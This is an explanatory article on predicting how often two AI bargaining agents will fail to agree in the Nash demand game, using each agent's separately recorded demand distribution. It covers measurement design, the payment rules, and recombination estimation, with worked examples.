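# Predicting bargaining disagreement between two agents from each agent's own demands

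## The demand game and the forecasting problem

The Nash demand game is a simple model of bargaining. Two agents try to divide a pie, a fixed sum such as 100 tokens. Each states a demand, the share it claims for itself, without seeing the other's. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded and any remainder is lost. If they add up to more than 100, both get nothing, and this outcome is called disagreement. The agents can be people or firms, and researchers now also run the game with AI models.

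In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), the mathematician John Nash set out to model negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each side chooses for itself and nothing binds the two to a joint plan. The demand game comes from the version he published in 1953. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) treats the demand game as the pure case of two sides that can both commit themselves to take-it-or-leave-it positions.

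Anyone who sends an agent into such a game would like to know how often it will get nothing against a particular counterpart. They can measure this by having the two agents play each other many times, or estimate it by recording each agent's demands separately and calculating how often they would be incompatible. The second method comes from experimental economics, where the subjects were people. Its use on AI agents is recent and only partly tested.

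### Every exact split is an equilibrium

The rules of the game don't determine which demands the agents will make, so the demands have to be measured. The game has many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose the agents demand 70 and 30 tokens. If the first agent raises its demand to 71, the total is 101 and it gets nothing. If it lowers its demand to 69, it gets 69 instead of 70. Likewise, the second agent would get nothing if it demanded 31, and one token less if it demanded 29. So 70 and 30 is an equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies to any other split of the 100 tokens. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) lists 50–50, 70–30, 80–20 and 50.55–49.45 among the infinitely many equilibria. If demands must be whole tokens, there are 101.

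An equilibrium is a pair of demands, but each agent chooses only one of them. An agent that expects a 70–30 split in its favour can sensibly demand 70, while a counterpart that expects an even split can sensibly demand 50. Their demands then total 120, so both get nothing.

Disagreement is certain in another equilibrium, where both agents demand all 100 tokens. Neither can gain by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. People in experiments do not seem to disagree for this reason. *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game* (Malueg, 2010) starts from the premise that their disagreements look like failures to coordinate on the same split.

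Nash singled out one split by smoothing the 100-token limit. In his smoothed game, demands totalling slightly more than 100 still have some chance of success, which falls quickly to zero as the overshoot grows. As the smoothing is reduced, the equilibria in which a deal remains possible converge on the split that maximises the product of the two shares, which is 50–50 for two agents who care only about their expected number of tokens. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, show that the argument can be adapted to favour any other split. They replace the product with a weighted one, x^α(100 − x)^(1−α), where x is the first agent's share. This is largest when x = 100α, so α = 0.7 gives 70–30 and α = 0.5 gives 50–50.

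A defender of the even split can fairly reply that Duman and Trockel's version gets an uneven split because it assumes the two agents judge the same overshoot differently. With α = 0.7, a pair of demands that would have a 50% chance in the symmetric version has a 61% chance in the first agent's payoff and a 31% chance in the second's. The dispute matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because it concerns the split that fully rational agents would settle on if they shared the right beliefs about each other, and two actual agents may not share such beliefs.

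Rational agents can fail to agree even when their beliefs about each other are correct. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen study equilibria in which both agents randomise. In the simplest kind, each agent chooses between a low and a high demand. Under Nash's payment rule, for example, each agent demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. A demand of 30 always succeeds, because the counterpart never claims more than 70. A demand of 70 succeeds only when the counterpart claims 30, so it earns 70 × 3/7 = 30 tokens on average. No other demand does better, so neither agent has a reason to change. Yet both agents demand 70 in (4/7)² of their meetings, so about a third of meetings end in disagreement. Connell and Rasmusen also solve the case in which demands spread over the whole range from 30 to 70, and their formulas give a failure rate of about 25%.

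In theory, then, two rational agents could always agree, never agree, or fail to agree at many rates in between. Finding the actual rate requires observing what the agents do.

### Sixteen agents make 120 pairs

The work of testing every pair grows quickly with the number of agents. K agents form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own matching, which is a batch of games between those two agents. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Measuring each agent once takes only K runs. A run is also a batch of games, but it records how often one agent makes each possible demand, averaged over a set of counterparts. This record is called the agent's solo demand distribution. Adding a seventeenth agent takes 16 new matchings with the first method and one new run with the second.

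The largest study of AI models in this game did not pair all of its models with each other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games, including the Nash demand game. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheap ones, played each other in all 120 pairs, with five trials per pair in each game. The other nine were frontier models that cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial. To save money, Affonso had them play only against scripted opponents, once per condition. As a result, there are no joint games for 180 of the 300 possible pairs, which are all the pairs that include a frontier model. The failure rate for any of those pairs has to be inferred from the two models' separate records.

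Cost alone is a weak reason to forecast instead of running the trials at this scale. Affonso's entire project cost $1,950, and even at the price of the most expensive model (about 15 cents a trial), five trials of the demand game for each missing pair would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. But a usable estimate of a failure rate takes far more than five trials, and the whole table has to be redone whenever a developer releases a new version or an operator rewrites an agent's instructions. Access is often the harder problem, because a company that is about to bargain with another company's agent may have no chance to rehearse against it, while it can test its own agent as much as it likes.

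Roughly speaking, K runs can stand in for all those matchings when an agent's demands do not depend on whom it faces. The simultaneous rule helps a good deal, because an agent cannot react to a demand it has not seen. It can still react to what it knows or guesses about the counterpart, such as its name, its reputation or how it played last time. If an agent claims 60 from strangers and 45 from a counterpart it believes to be stubborn, no single distribution of demands describes its play against both.

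### Self-play and cross-play

The easiest counterpart to obtain for an AI agent is a copy of itself. Matching an agent with its own copy is called self-play, and matching it with a different agent is called cross-play. Self-play also matters in practice because, as *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) points out, the agents in one system often run on the same underlying model, with separate contexts and no shared memory. That study therefore has independent copies of a model play one-shot games without communication. Some of its games reward the copies for choosing the same action, and others require them to take different roles.

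Two copies of an agent can succeed in the demand game with either matching or different demands. If each demands 50, they use up the pie. To reach a 70–30 split, they would have to take different roles, and identical copies with identical instructions can decide only by chance which of them gets the 70.

An agent's failure rate in self-play is a poor guide to cross-play because it leaves out what the agent demanded. Suppose agent A always demands 60, B always demands 40 and C always demands 45. In self-play, A fails every time, while B and C never fail and so have the same failure rate. But A always reaches a deal with B and never with C. The agents' self-play demands would have been enough to predict these outcomes, provided they make the same demands to strangers as to their copies.

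Researchers already score games between players who never met. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related game, the Bargaining Table, in which two players simultaneously assign each of several disks on a board to themselves or to the other. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. The equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which they agree on every disk, so five disks allow 32 equilibria, and the players face the same problem of settling on one. The study pairs a language model's choices with the recorded choices of people who had played the game in an experiment published in 2020. They could not have been responding to the model, so the scores are good estimates of live play only if the people would have made the same choices against it.

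### One claim or several rounds

Most real bargaining takes more than one move, so an agent's first demand may be a poor predictor of whether a deal will follow. In the standard multi-round model, the two sides take turns proposing a split, and each delay makes the pie less valuable. Binmore and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which each agent always makes the same offer and accepts anything at or above a fixed threshold.

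Suppose each round of delay cuts the value of the pie by 10%. Whichever agent goes first asks for 52.6, and the other accepts the remaining 47.4, because refusing would bring it 52.6 one round later, which is worth 47.4 today. If both agents made this opening demand in the one-shot game, the demands would add up to more than 105 and both agents would get nothing. In the multi-round game they settle at once, because each agent's acceptance threshold is 47.4, which leaves room for a deal.

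In a negotiation with several rounds, disagreement depends on the least each agent will finally accept. If the two minimums add up to more than the pie, no number of rounds will produce a deal. A forecast based on opening demands will usually predict too many failures, since agents open high and then come down.

Agents can fail to reach a deal even when one is possible. Binmore and colleagues describe a model in which agents whose opening demands clash must each decide, again simultaneously, whether to concede or hold out. If both hold out, they get nothing. In a version by the economist Vincent Crawford, agents face a penalty for backing down, but don't know its size when they make their demands. Impasse is then possible, and a larger penalty need not make it less likely. If an agent can bind itself to hold out for some share, the bargaining reduces to the one-shot game, with all its equilibria.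 Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often do this, since an opponent can dismiss a final offer as bluster. A software agent might come closer to binding itself if its operator has written a fixed minimum into its instructions.

Playing the demand game repeatedly differs from playing it once. Affonso's models played ten rounds against the same counterpart, and each could see all the previous rounds. Both agents made their demands simultaneously in every round, but from the second round on, a demand may partly be a response to what the counterpart did earlier. An average over all ten rounds mixes the agent's habits with these responses.

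### Why the average demand is not enough

Predicting a deal whenever two agents' average demands fit into the pie works badly, because both agents get nothing whether their demands exceed the pie by one token or by fifty. Suppose one agent always demands 50 tokens of a 100-token pie, and the other demands 49 half the time and 51 the other half. Their averages add up to exactly 100, so the rule always predicts a deal, but half of their meetings end with nothing for either side.

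Average demands can also wrongly predict disagreement. If two agents each claim 45 out of 100 nine times in ten, and all 100 the tenth time, each has an average demand of 50.5. These averages add up to more than 100, yet most of the agents' meetings end in a deal.

In Rasmusen's own model, too, the chance of a breakdown can't be inferred from an even split. Each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness brings a larger share if there is a deal but makes a breakdown more likely. In equilibrium the two sides always split the pie 50–50. Yet the breakdown rate is 50% in Rasmusen's first example, and it drops to a third, to 17% and on towards zero as he changes how sharply the risk rises with toughness.

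Affonso's measures for the demand game are the average share a model claims and the standard deviation of its claims within a trial. The standard deviation helps, but agents with the same average and standard deviation can still differ in how often they demand more than their counterpart leaves. To work that out, one needs to know how often the agent makes each demand.

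## Measuring one agent's distribution of demands

To find out how often an agent makes each demand, an experimenter fixes the pie and the rules, chooses opponents, decides what to tell the agent about them, and has it play many times. The opponents, together called the counterpart panel, can be people, other AI models, or scripts (short programs that bargain by a fixed rule). The resulting table of frequencies might show, for example, that the agent demanded 45 tokens in 10% of its games, 50 in 80% and 55 in 10%.

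### The pie, the role and the wording

Counting a pie in cents instead of dollars leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, but it can change how a language model plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured cooperation in six models, with prompts in five languages and payoffs at ten scales. The choice of model accounted for 44.8% of the variation. The payoff scale accounted for 4.3% on its own, and differences in how the models reacted to it accounted for another 19.1%. Dividing a pie is a different task from cooperating, so the effect on demands could be smaller or larger. A distribution recorded with 100 tokens may therefore not hold for a million-dollar contract, and a correction for scale that works for one model may not work for another.

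An agent that will both buy and sell also needs a separate run for each role, because its demands can differ between them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. Against the top models of other developers, Google's Gemini captured 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. The average, 57.5%, is not accurate for either role. These are shares after bargaining, not first demands, but averaging demands over roles would hide differences in the same way.

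The operator's instructions can matter more than either. Liang and Xu also varied how patient the prompt told each agent to be, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. A demand distribution therefore describes a model under particular instructions.

The answer format also affects what a model chooses. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models five decisions from standard economic games, first letting them answer freely and then making them choose from 21 listed options. The average answer changed significantly in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Wang and colleagues recommend open-ended answers and advise against assigning the model a persona, such as an occupation, unless the research calls for one. For a forecast, it is better to use the prompt that the agent will have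 in actual use, including any persona.

### Scripts and live opponents

The choice of panel matters only when the agent has something to react to, such as a description of the opponent, its earlier demands or its offers. Scripted opponents let the experimenter control what the agent reacts to. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines two extreme scripts for bargaining by alternating offers. The Tough script never accepts an offer and only proposes deals that give it the highest possible payoff, so playing against it shows how much an agent will give up to get a deal. The Soft script accepts any offer and proposes a deal at random if it moves first, so playing against it shows how much an agent asks for when nobody resists.

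Other scripts fall between these extremes. A script that walks away after two refusals can show whether the agent lowers its demand in time, provided the agent has some reason to expect the walkout. A script that concedes on a schedule can help locate the agent's limit. Suppose it claims 80 of the 100 tokens at first and 5 fewer in each later round. An agent willing to settle for 40 can accept in the fifth round, when the script claims 60. But an agent that spots the pattern has a reason to wait for more, so the round in which it accepts may reflect its patience more than its limit.

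In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for testing agents against scripted opponents instead of live models. When two language models fail to agree, an observer often can't tell which of them caused the failure, because nobody knows what the opponent wanted or how it decides. They therefore wrote a simulated counterpart whose limits, urgency and decision rule are known to the experimenter and hidden from the agent. Four of its six versions combine two settings: whether its prices respond mainly to the agent's recent moves or to its own hidden limits, and whether its messages give honest clues about its stance. The fifth adds random noise, and the sixth bargains aggressively. All 13 language models they tested faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results came from the models under test.

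The drawback of this control is that the agent may never face opponents that behave like the scripts. Live models are closer to what it will face, but their own bargaining behavior affects the measurement. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the top model in Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other developers' models. A panel of Qwen sellers would make almost any buyer look demanding. Live panels also go out of date as developers replace their models, whereas a script will behave the same way in five years.

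Whichever opponents the experimenter picks, their proportions affect the result. If p_j(d) is how often the agent demands d against opponent j, and w_j is that opponent's share of the games, the solo demand distribution is

p(d) = w_1 p_1(d) + w_2 p_2(d) + … + w_n p_n(d).

Suppose an agent learns to claim 30 against a tough script and 75 against a soft one. With equal numbers of games, its average demand is 52.5, which it never makes. If a new counterpart always claims 40, the agent's demand of 75 is too high for a deal but its demand of 30 is not, so the forecast is 50% disagreement. If four in five of the panel's games had been against the soft script, the forecast would be 80%, even though the agent would respond to each script in the same way.

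The right weights for the average depend on its purpose. The sensible choice is to weight each opponent by how often the agent is likely to meet it, though the experimenter may know this only roughly. Storing the results for each opponent separately lets anyone who later has better estimates recalculate the average without running new games.

### What a rigid opponent reveals

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, covers nine variants of language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and simple scripts, including a Tough one. Each pair had to divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently, so a deal could be good for both. In the demand game, by contrast, one side's extra token always comes from the other's share or from the unclaimed remainder.

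Smithline and colleagues analysed the results as an empirical meta-game, in which people each choose an agent to bargain for them and the payoffs for each combination of agents are the average scores from actual play. An equilibrium is then a mix of agents instead of a pair of demands. An agent's regret is how much more its user could have earned with the best alternative. They also measured welfare, the total value both sides received, and envy-freeness, which holds when neither side would prefer the other's items. They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the recorded games.

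OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness, and they were the hardest to exploit. The Tough script exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is of little use now, but the test is still useful. A rigid opponent forces an agent to choose between accepting a poor deal, which rewards rigidity, and refusing, which leaves both sides with nothing.

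A low score against Tough is therefore hard to use in a forecast, because an agent can score low either by giving in or by holding out. An agent that gives in will probably reach a deal with almost anyone, while one that holds out will often fail to agree with demanding counterparts. The experimenter has to record offers and refusals as well as payoffs to tell them apart. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) similarly warns that very different bargainers can have similar total gains. In its trading game, language models accepted most offers, while agents programmed to maximise their gains by Bayesian calculation often refused.

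Smithline and colleagues also tried prompts with increasing amounts of strategic advice, which reduced blatant mistakes. Some disagreements in a test with a minimal prompt may therefore come from confusion about the game, and an agent with a fuller prompt might not repeat them.

### What the agent knows about its opponent

Researchers can run different experiments by telling the agent nothing about its opponent, or by telling it that the opponent is an AI model, which model it is, or how it has played before. Hiding the opponent's identity gives the cleanest estimate of how the agent treats strangers. A negotiation game run by Softmax largely does this by having players bargain under anonymous aliases. Every match has a new pairing, new items and new valuations, so nothing a player learns about one opponent helps against the next.

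Anonymity is harder to maintain when the agents can chat, because an opponent's writing style may reveal its identity. The experimenter could allow only numbers, but that changes the behaviour under study. When Liang and Xu removed free text from negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. If the deployed agents will write to each other, the test should probably allow it too, even if this sometimes reveals the opponent's identity. If the deployed agent will know whom it is facing, a blind test does not measure the relevant behaviour.

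### Finding the lowest acceptable share

In bargaining with several rounds, an agent's opening offer can be far from the least it will accept. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of an early Gemini model haggle over an item. In one example, the seller's instructions set a minimum price of $1,000 and the buyer's set a maximum of $1,100, so the pie was the $100 between them. The seller opened at $2,000, a demand for ten times the pie. It then dropped to $1,500 and later to $1,200, and the two eventually reached a deal.

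Agents differ in how far they move from their opening offers, so subtracting a standard amount from every opening offer won't solve the problem. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people opened near $230,000, the middle of the range in which a deal was possible, and settled there too. The language models acting as buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, in effect claiming all the gains from a deal. Negotiations between copies of GPT-4.1-mini also tended to end at $225,000.

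Opening offers are still worth recording because they can help predict disagreement, even though they are poor estimates of an agent's limit. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), an experiment with people, a more aggressive opening offer made disagreement more likely but led to a better share when there was a deal.

One way to find the limit is to ask for it in advance. The strategy method, which grew out of a procedure the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, has each player state a response to every situation that might arise. This is especially useful for collecting data on rare situations. In *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, Brandts and Charness (2011) describe a game played by 66 pairs in which only five first movers passed the decision on to their partners. Asking the partners in advance produced 66 observations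 instead of the five that would have come from waiting for actual decisions.

People might plan one thing and do another, so Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons between the strategy method, in which people state their responses in advance, and actual responses. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. This is fairly reassuring in general, but less so for refusals, which a disagreement forecast depends on. In all five studies with evidence on punishing or rejecting others, people did so more when they faced an actual choice than when they planned ahead.

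The clearest example comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In an experiment by Oxoby and McLeish, about half of the responders said in advance that they would accept 3 out of 10. When they received such an offer, only just over a tenth accepted. Brandts and Charness lacked the data to test this difference statistically. If the difference is real, limits stated in advance are too low, and forecasts based on them will predict too few disagreements.

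In another ultimatum experiment, by contrast, Olivier Armantier let responders state the minimum they would accept, see the offer and then change their minds. They changed their minds only 5.9% of the time, most often when the offer was just below their stated minimum. Presumably many of those who did decided that the offer was close enough.

The phrasing of the question may matter more than its timing. Brandts and Charness also describe an experiment by Blount and Bazerman with a $10 pie. When people were asked for the smallest amount they would accept, the median answer was $5.00. When they instead considered a series of specific offers, the median minimum was $2.50. If the pie is 100, two agents with minimums of 50 can agree only on an even split, while two with minimums of 25 can agree on any split from 25–75 to 75–25.

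Language models can give even more extreme answers. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the minimum it would accept in a $100 ultimatum game, it answered $1 in all 100 runs. This is close to the textbook answer for a player who cares only about money and cannot make a counteroffer. It is weak evidence of the minimum the same model would accept with several rounds left.

The alternative is to watch which offers the agent refuses. If it refuses 35 tokens and later accepts 42, its limit seems to lie between them. But an agent may refuse an acceptable offer because it hopes for a better one. The seller in Deng and colleagues' example gave that reason for turning down $1,050, which was $50 above its minimum and would have given it half the pie. Limits can also shift during a negotiation. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a language model acting as a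 buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480 before the deal.

A final offer avoids the first of these problems, because an agent that refuses it gets nothing. The experimenter can vary the final offer from game to game and record how often the agent accepts each amount. Suppose it accepts 20 tokens in 10% of games, 30 tokens in 40% and 40 tokens in 90%. Then its lowest acceptable share is 20 or less in 10% of games, between 20 and 30 in 30%, between 30 and 40 in 50%, and above 40 in the last 10%. For multi-round bargaining, this distribution replaces the distribution of demands. The final offer should come at the end of an ordinary negotiation, since the agent may react differently to an ultimatum made without any earlier bargaining.

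An agent may not keep to the limit in its operator's instructions, so reading the limit from them is unreliable. In early trials, Deng and colleagues found that their agents sometimes treated the minimum price as a target and compromised on it. The researchers had to repeat in the prompt that the minimum was absolute, and even then there were rare exceptions.

### Drawing and recording the demands

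The number of games needed depends on how rare the important demands are. Suppose an agent demands more than 50 tokens in 10% of games. There is a 59% chance that five independent games will include no such demand. In 100 games, the observed rate will usually fall between 7% and 13%.

Some models hardly vary. In Wang and colleagues' games, the typical spread of GPT-4o's answers was about 5% of the available range, compared with 23% for people. For such a model, running the same prompt another hundred times adds little. The money would be better spent on testing several reasonable wordings of the rules, because a hundred identical answers can all change when the wording does.

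Part of the variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next word. If a model that answers directly has probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on for its possible answers at temperature 1, then at temperature T they become proportional to p_1^(1/T), p_2^(1/T) and so on. Suppose that at temperature 1 it demands 50 with probability 60% and 60 with probability 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a 60 drops to 31%, and at zero the model always demands 50. Against a counterpart that always claims 45, the disagreement rate therefore falls from 40% to 31% to zero. Raising the temperature doesn't remove a model's bias towards certain answers, though. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models asked for random numbers still clearly favoured some numbers at very high temperatures.

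Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to how consistent the models' economic choices were. But a model's demands can become more or less spread out while its consistency score stays the same. Wang and colleagues recommend the developer's default temperature, which suits a forecast only if the deployed agent will use it too. They also recommend fixing the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, so that others can reproduce the results. For repeated draws, each game needs its own recorded seed, because reusing one may produce the same answer each time.

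Repeated rounds with a visible history create a different problem, because an agent may adjust its demands in response to its opponent's earlier ones. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), pairs of language models played a divide-a-dollar game for five rounds. In one match, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium demanded $0.40, was shown that its opponent had demanded $0.50, and then raised its demand to $0.45. The opponent raised its own demand to $0.75, so both got nothing.

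Treating such rounds as independent draws makes the data look more precise than they are. If demands within a match have a correlation of ρ and each match has m rounds, the variance of an estimated average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with the same number of independent demands. With ten rounds, as in Affonso's matches, and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 demands from a hundred matches give only about as much information as 182 independent ones. Using only first-round demands avoids this problem, provided each match starts in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

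The record should also include games in which the agent gave no usable answer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that has models play game-theoretic scenarios, scores each pair only on the scenarios where both answers are readable. That is reasonable for comparing strategies, but in a real negotiation an unreadable demand may well mean no deal, so a forecaster should report how often demands are unreadable, as Wang and colleagues advise.

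Demands often cluster on round numbers. When *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested language models as investment advisers without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5. *LLM-SAA* (2026) found similar clusters in what people, and models imitating them, said they would pay for a product. But the clustering depends on the task. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models trained to follow instructions almost never chose a multiple of 10 when asked only to pick a number up to 100. The experimenter therefore has to measure clustering in the bargaining game itself.

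These clusters are a good reason to keep the exact demands rather than fit a smooth curve to them. Suppose two agents each demand 45 in 10% of games, 50 in 80% and 55 in 10%. If their demands are independent, they disagree only when one demands 55 and the other at least 50, which happens 17% of the time. If each agent's demands are replaced with a bell curve of the same average and spread, the predicted disagreement rate is 50%, because their combined demand is above 100 half the time.

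## Combining two distributions into a disagreement rate

Suppose an experimenter has recorded how two agents, A and B, bargain over 100 tokens. A demands 40 in 20% of its games, 50 in 50% and 60 in 30%. B demands 40 in 30% of its games, 50 in 50% and 60 in 20%. Their average demands are 51 and 49, which add up to exactly 100. But if the agents' demands are independent, they will disagree in 31% of their games.

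### Adding up the incompatible demands

To get this figure, take A's demands one at a time and work out how often B claims more than A leaves.

If A demands 40, it leaves 60. B never demands more than 60, so they always reach a deal. If A demands 50, they disagree only when B demands 60, which happens 20% of the time. A demands 50 in half of its games, so these disagreements make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all games. If A demands 60, it leaves 40, and B demands more than that 70% of the time. A demands 60 in 30% of its games, so this adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, for a total disagreement rate of 31%.

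For any two agents, the calculation is

D(A, B) = the sum, over every demand x, of p_A(x) × P(B demands more than 100 − x),

where p_A(x) is how often A demands x. The result is the independence forecast. Multiplying the frequencies is correct only if B's demands are equally likely whatever A demands. If the agents adjust to each other, the actual rate can be well above or below the forecast.

The table below lists how often each pair of demands should come up, with the disagreements in bold.

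| | B demands 40 | B demands 50 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| A demands 50 | 15% | 25% | **10%** |
| A demands 60 | 9% | **15%** | **6%** |

The same formula forecasts self-play if one agent's frequencies are used for both players. Two copies of A disagree in 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 39% of games, and two copies of B in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 24%. The average of these rates, 31.5%, is very close to the forecast for A against B, but only because the two agents' distributions are similar.

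A's operator can also use the calculation to see which demands earn the most. Against B, a demand of 40 always succeeds and earns 40 tokens. A demand of 50 succeeds 80% of the time, so it also earns 40 on average. A demand of 60 succeeds only 30% of the time and earns 18 on average, so A would do better against B if it never demanded 60. With its current demands, A earns an average of 33.4 tokens per game and B earns 31.9. Of the 34.7 tokens that neither gets, 31 are lost to disagreement and 3.7 are left over when the two demands add up to less than 100.

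The same formula, applied to the agents' lowest acceptable shares, gives the rate at which no deal is possible in bargaining over several rounds. The actual failure rate may be higher.

In Affonso's games, the models' average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the pie, and those of Anthropic's models ranged from 32% to 41%. The formula uses the frequency of each demand, so it can't be applied to these averages alone.

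### Smooth distributions

If an agent can demand any fraction of a token, the sum becomes an integral:

D(A, B) = ∫ f_A(x) [1 − F_B(100 − x)] dx.

f_A is the density of A's demands, which describes how they spread over the range, and F_B(y) is the chance that B demands y or less. The part in square brackets is still the chance that B demands more than A leaves.

Suppose one agent's demands are spread evenly between 40 and 60, and the other's between 35 and 55. When the first agent demands x, the two demands total more than 100 with probability (x − 45)/20 if x is above 45, and never if x is lower. Averaging over x gives a forecast disagreement rate of 28%, even though the average demands total only 95.

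Smoothing clustered demands inflates the forecast in the running example too. A's and B's demands each have a standard deviation of 7. If both distributions were normal, their total would be normal too, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 9.9. Half of it would be above 100, so the forecast would be 50% instead of 31%.

The error comes from the 38% of games between A and B in which the demands total exactly 100: 4% in which A demands 40 and B 60, 25% in which both demand 50, and 9% in which A demands 60 and B 40. Under a smooth curve, an exact total of 100 has zero probability. Using the curve in effect counts half of these games as failures, which adds 19 points to the correct 31%.

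A partial remedy is to measure the part of the bell curve above the halfway point between 100 and the lowest total that fails. The totals in the example move in steps of 10, so the lowest total that fails is 110 and the halfway point is 105. The part of the curve above 105 is 30.7%, which is nearly right. The remedy is less accurate for the earlier pair of agents that mostly demand 50 and occasionally 45 or 55. Their halfway point is 102.5, and the bell curve gives 21%, while the correct figure is 17%.

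### Exact fits and other payment rules

Two demands often total exactly the amount available, so the forecaster has to check whether the game counts that as agreement. Affonso's game pays both models when their demands total exactly 100, and the game in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* does the same at exactly $1. If a game instead required the total to be below 100, the forecast disagreement rate for A and B would rise from 31% to 69%.

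That forecast assumes that neither agent reacts to the stricter rule, which is unlikely if the instructions mention it. If A lowered each of its demands by just one token, to 39, 49 and 59, every exact fit would become a total of 99 and the forecast would be 31% again. Under the usual rule, adding one token to each of A's demands would raise the forecast from 31% to 69%. Rounding a demand of 51 down to 50 can therefore cause a very large error.

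Other versions of the game change what happens when the agents ask for too much. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), two players divide a prize of 20. If their demands total more than 20, the player with the lower demand still receives 80% of it, and the other gets nothing. If those demands are equal, both players get nothing.

Under this rule, with a pie of 100, A's and B's demands would still add up to more than 100 in 31% of games, but in most of those games one of them would be paid. Both would get nothing only when both demanded 60, which happens in 6% of games. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether "disagreement" means that the demands were incompatible or that nobody received anything.

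The rule also changes what a sensible agent demands. If the other side demands the whole prize of 20, an agent gets nothing under the usual rule whatever it does, but under this one it can demand 19 and receive 15.2. Uneven splits also become less stable. If two players divide the prize 14–6, the one receiving 6 can demand 13 instead and receive 10.4. Demands recorded under this rule are therefore poor evidence of what the same model would demand when incompatible claims leave both sides with nothing.

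A third rule removes disagreement. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents simultaneously state how many hats, books and balls they will keep, with ten of each available. If their claims for an item total more than ten, the game divides the ten in proportion to the claims. Under such a rule, A's demand for 60 tokens and B's demand for 50 would become shares of about 54.5 and 45.5. Asking for more never reduces an agent's share, so an agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to demand less. A forecaster who applied its demands to the ordinary demand game would predict constant disagreement.

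### Scoring pairs that never met

The experimenter doesn't know the agents' true frequencies and has only a list of demands from each, such as 50 from A and 50 from B. Pairing each of A's demands with each of B's produces 2,500 combinations, and the estimated disagreement rate is the share that total more than 100. If A's list contains ten 40s, twenty-five 50s and fifteen 60s, and B's contains fifteen 40s, twenty-five 50s and ten 60s, then 775 of the combinations exceed 100, which is 31%. Counting combinations gives the same answer as putting the observed frequencies into the formula.

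Economists call this method recombination and developed it for experiments with people. *Ideal Bootstrapping and Exact Recombination* (Bergstrom, Bergstrom and Garratt, 2009) traces it to 1993 work by Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel, who used the strategy method to study ultimatum games with incomplete information. This let them calculate what would have happened between any proposer and any responder, and so estimate the distribution of profits.

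Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, applied the idea to matching games, where two people win only if they give the same answer without communicating. In a later experiment by Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), reported in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, Swiss officer candidates had to name the same town as a partner. In the first wave, 63% of those with an unfamiliar partner wrote Bern. From the full set of answers, Gächter and colleagues estimated that two such participants would match about 46% of the time. They left out the partners' answers because they wanted to compare the spread of answers across groups. As they point out, the result measures potential coordination, since it pairs participants with people they were not trying to match.

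Mullin and Reiley (2006), in *Recombinant Estimation for Normal-Form Games with Applications to Auctions and Bargaining*, turned the idea into a general statistical method and applied it to a two-player sealed-bid auction and an ultimatum game. Recombining the players' choices improved the estimates as much as collecting 40% to 200% more data would have, and they expected larger gains in games with three or more players. *GT-HarmBench* uses a similar approach to score language models against one another.

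Recombination removes the luck in which demands are paired. If A and B play 50 actual games, the experimenter sees only 50 of the 2,500 possible pairings of their demands. A's 60s may happen to be paired with B's 40s more often than usual, which makes the observed disagreement rate too low. Recombination averages over all 2,500 pairings, but it cannot correct a list that happens to contain too many 60s.

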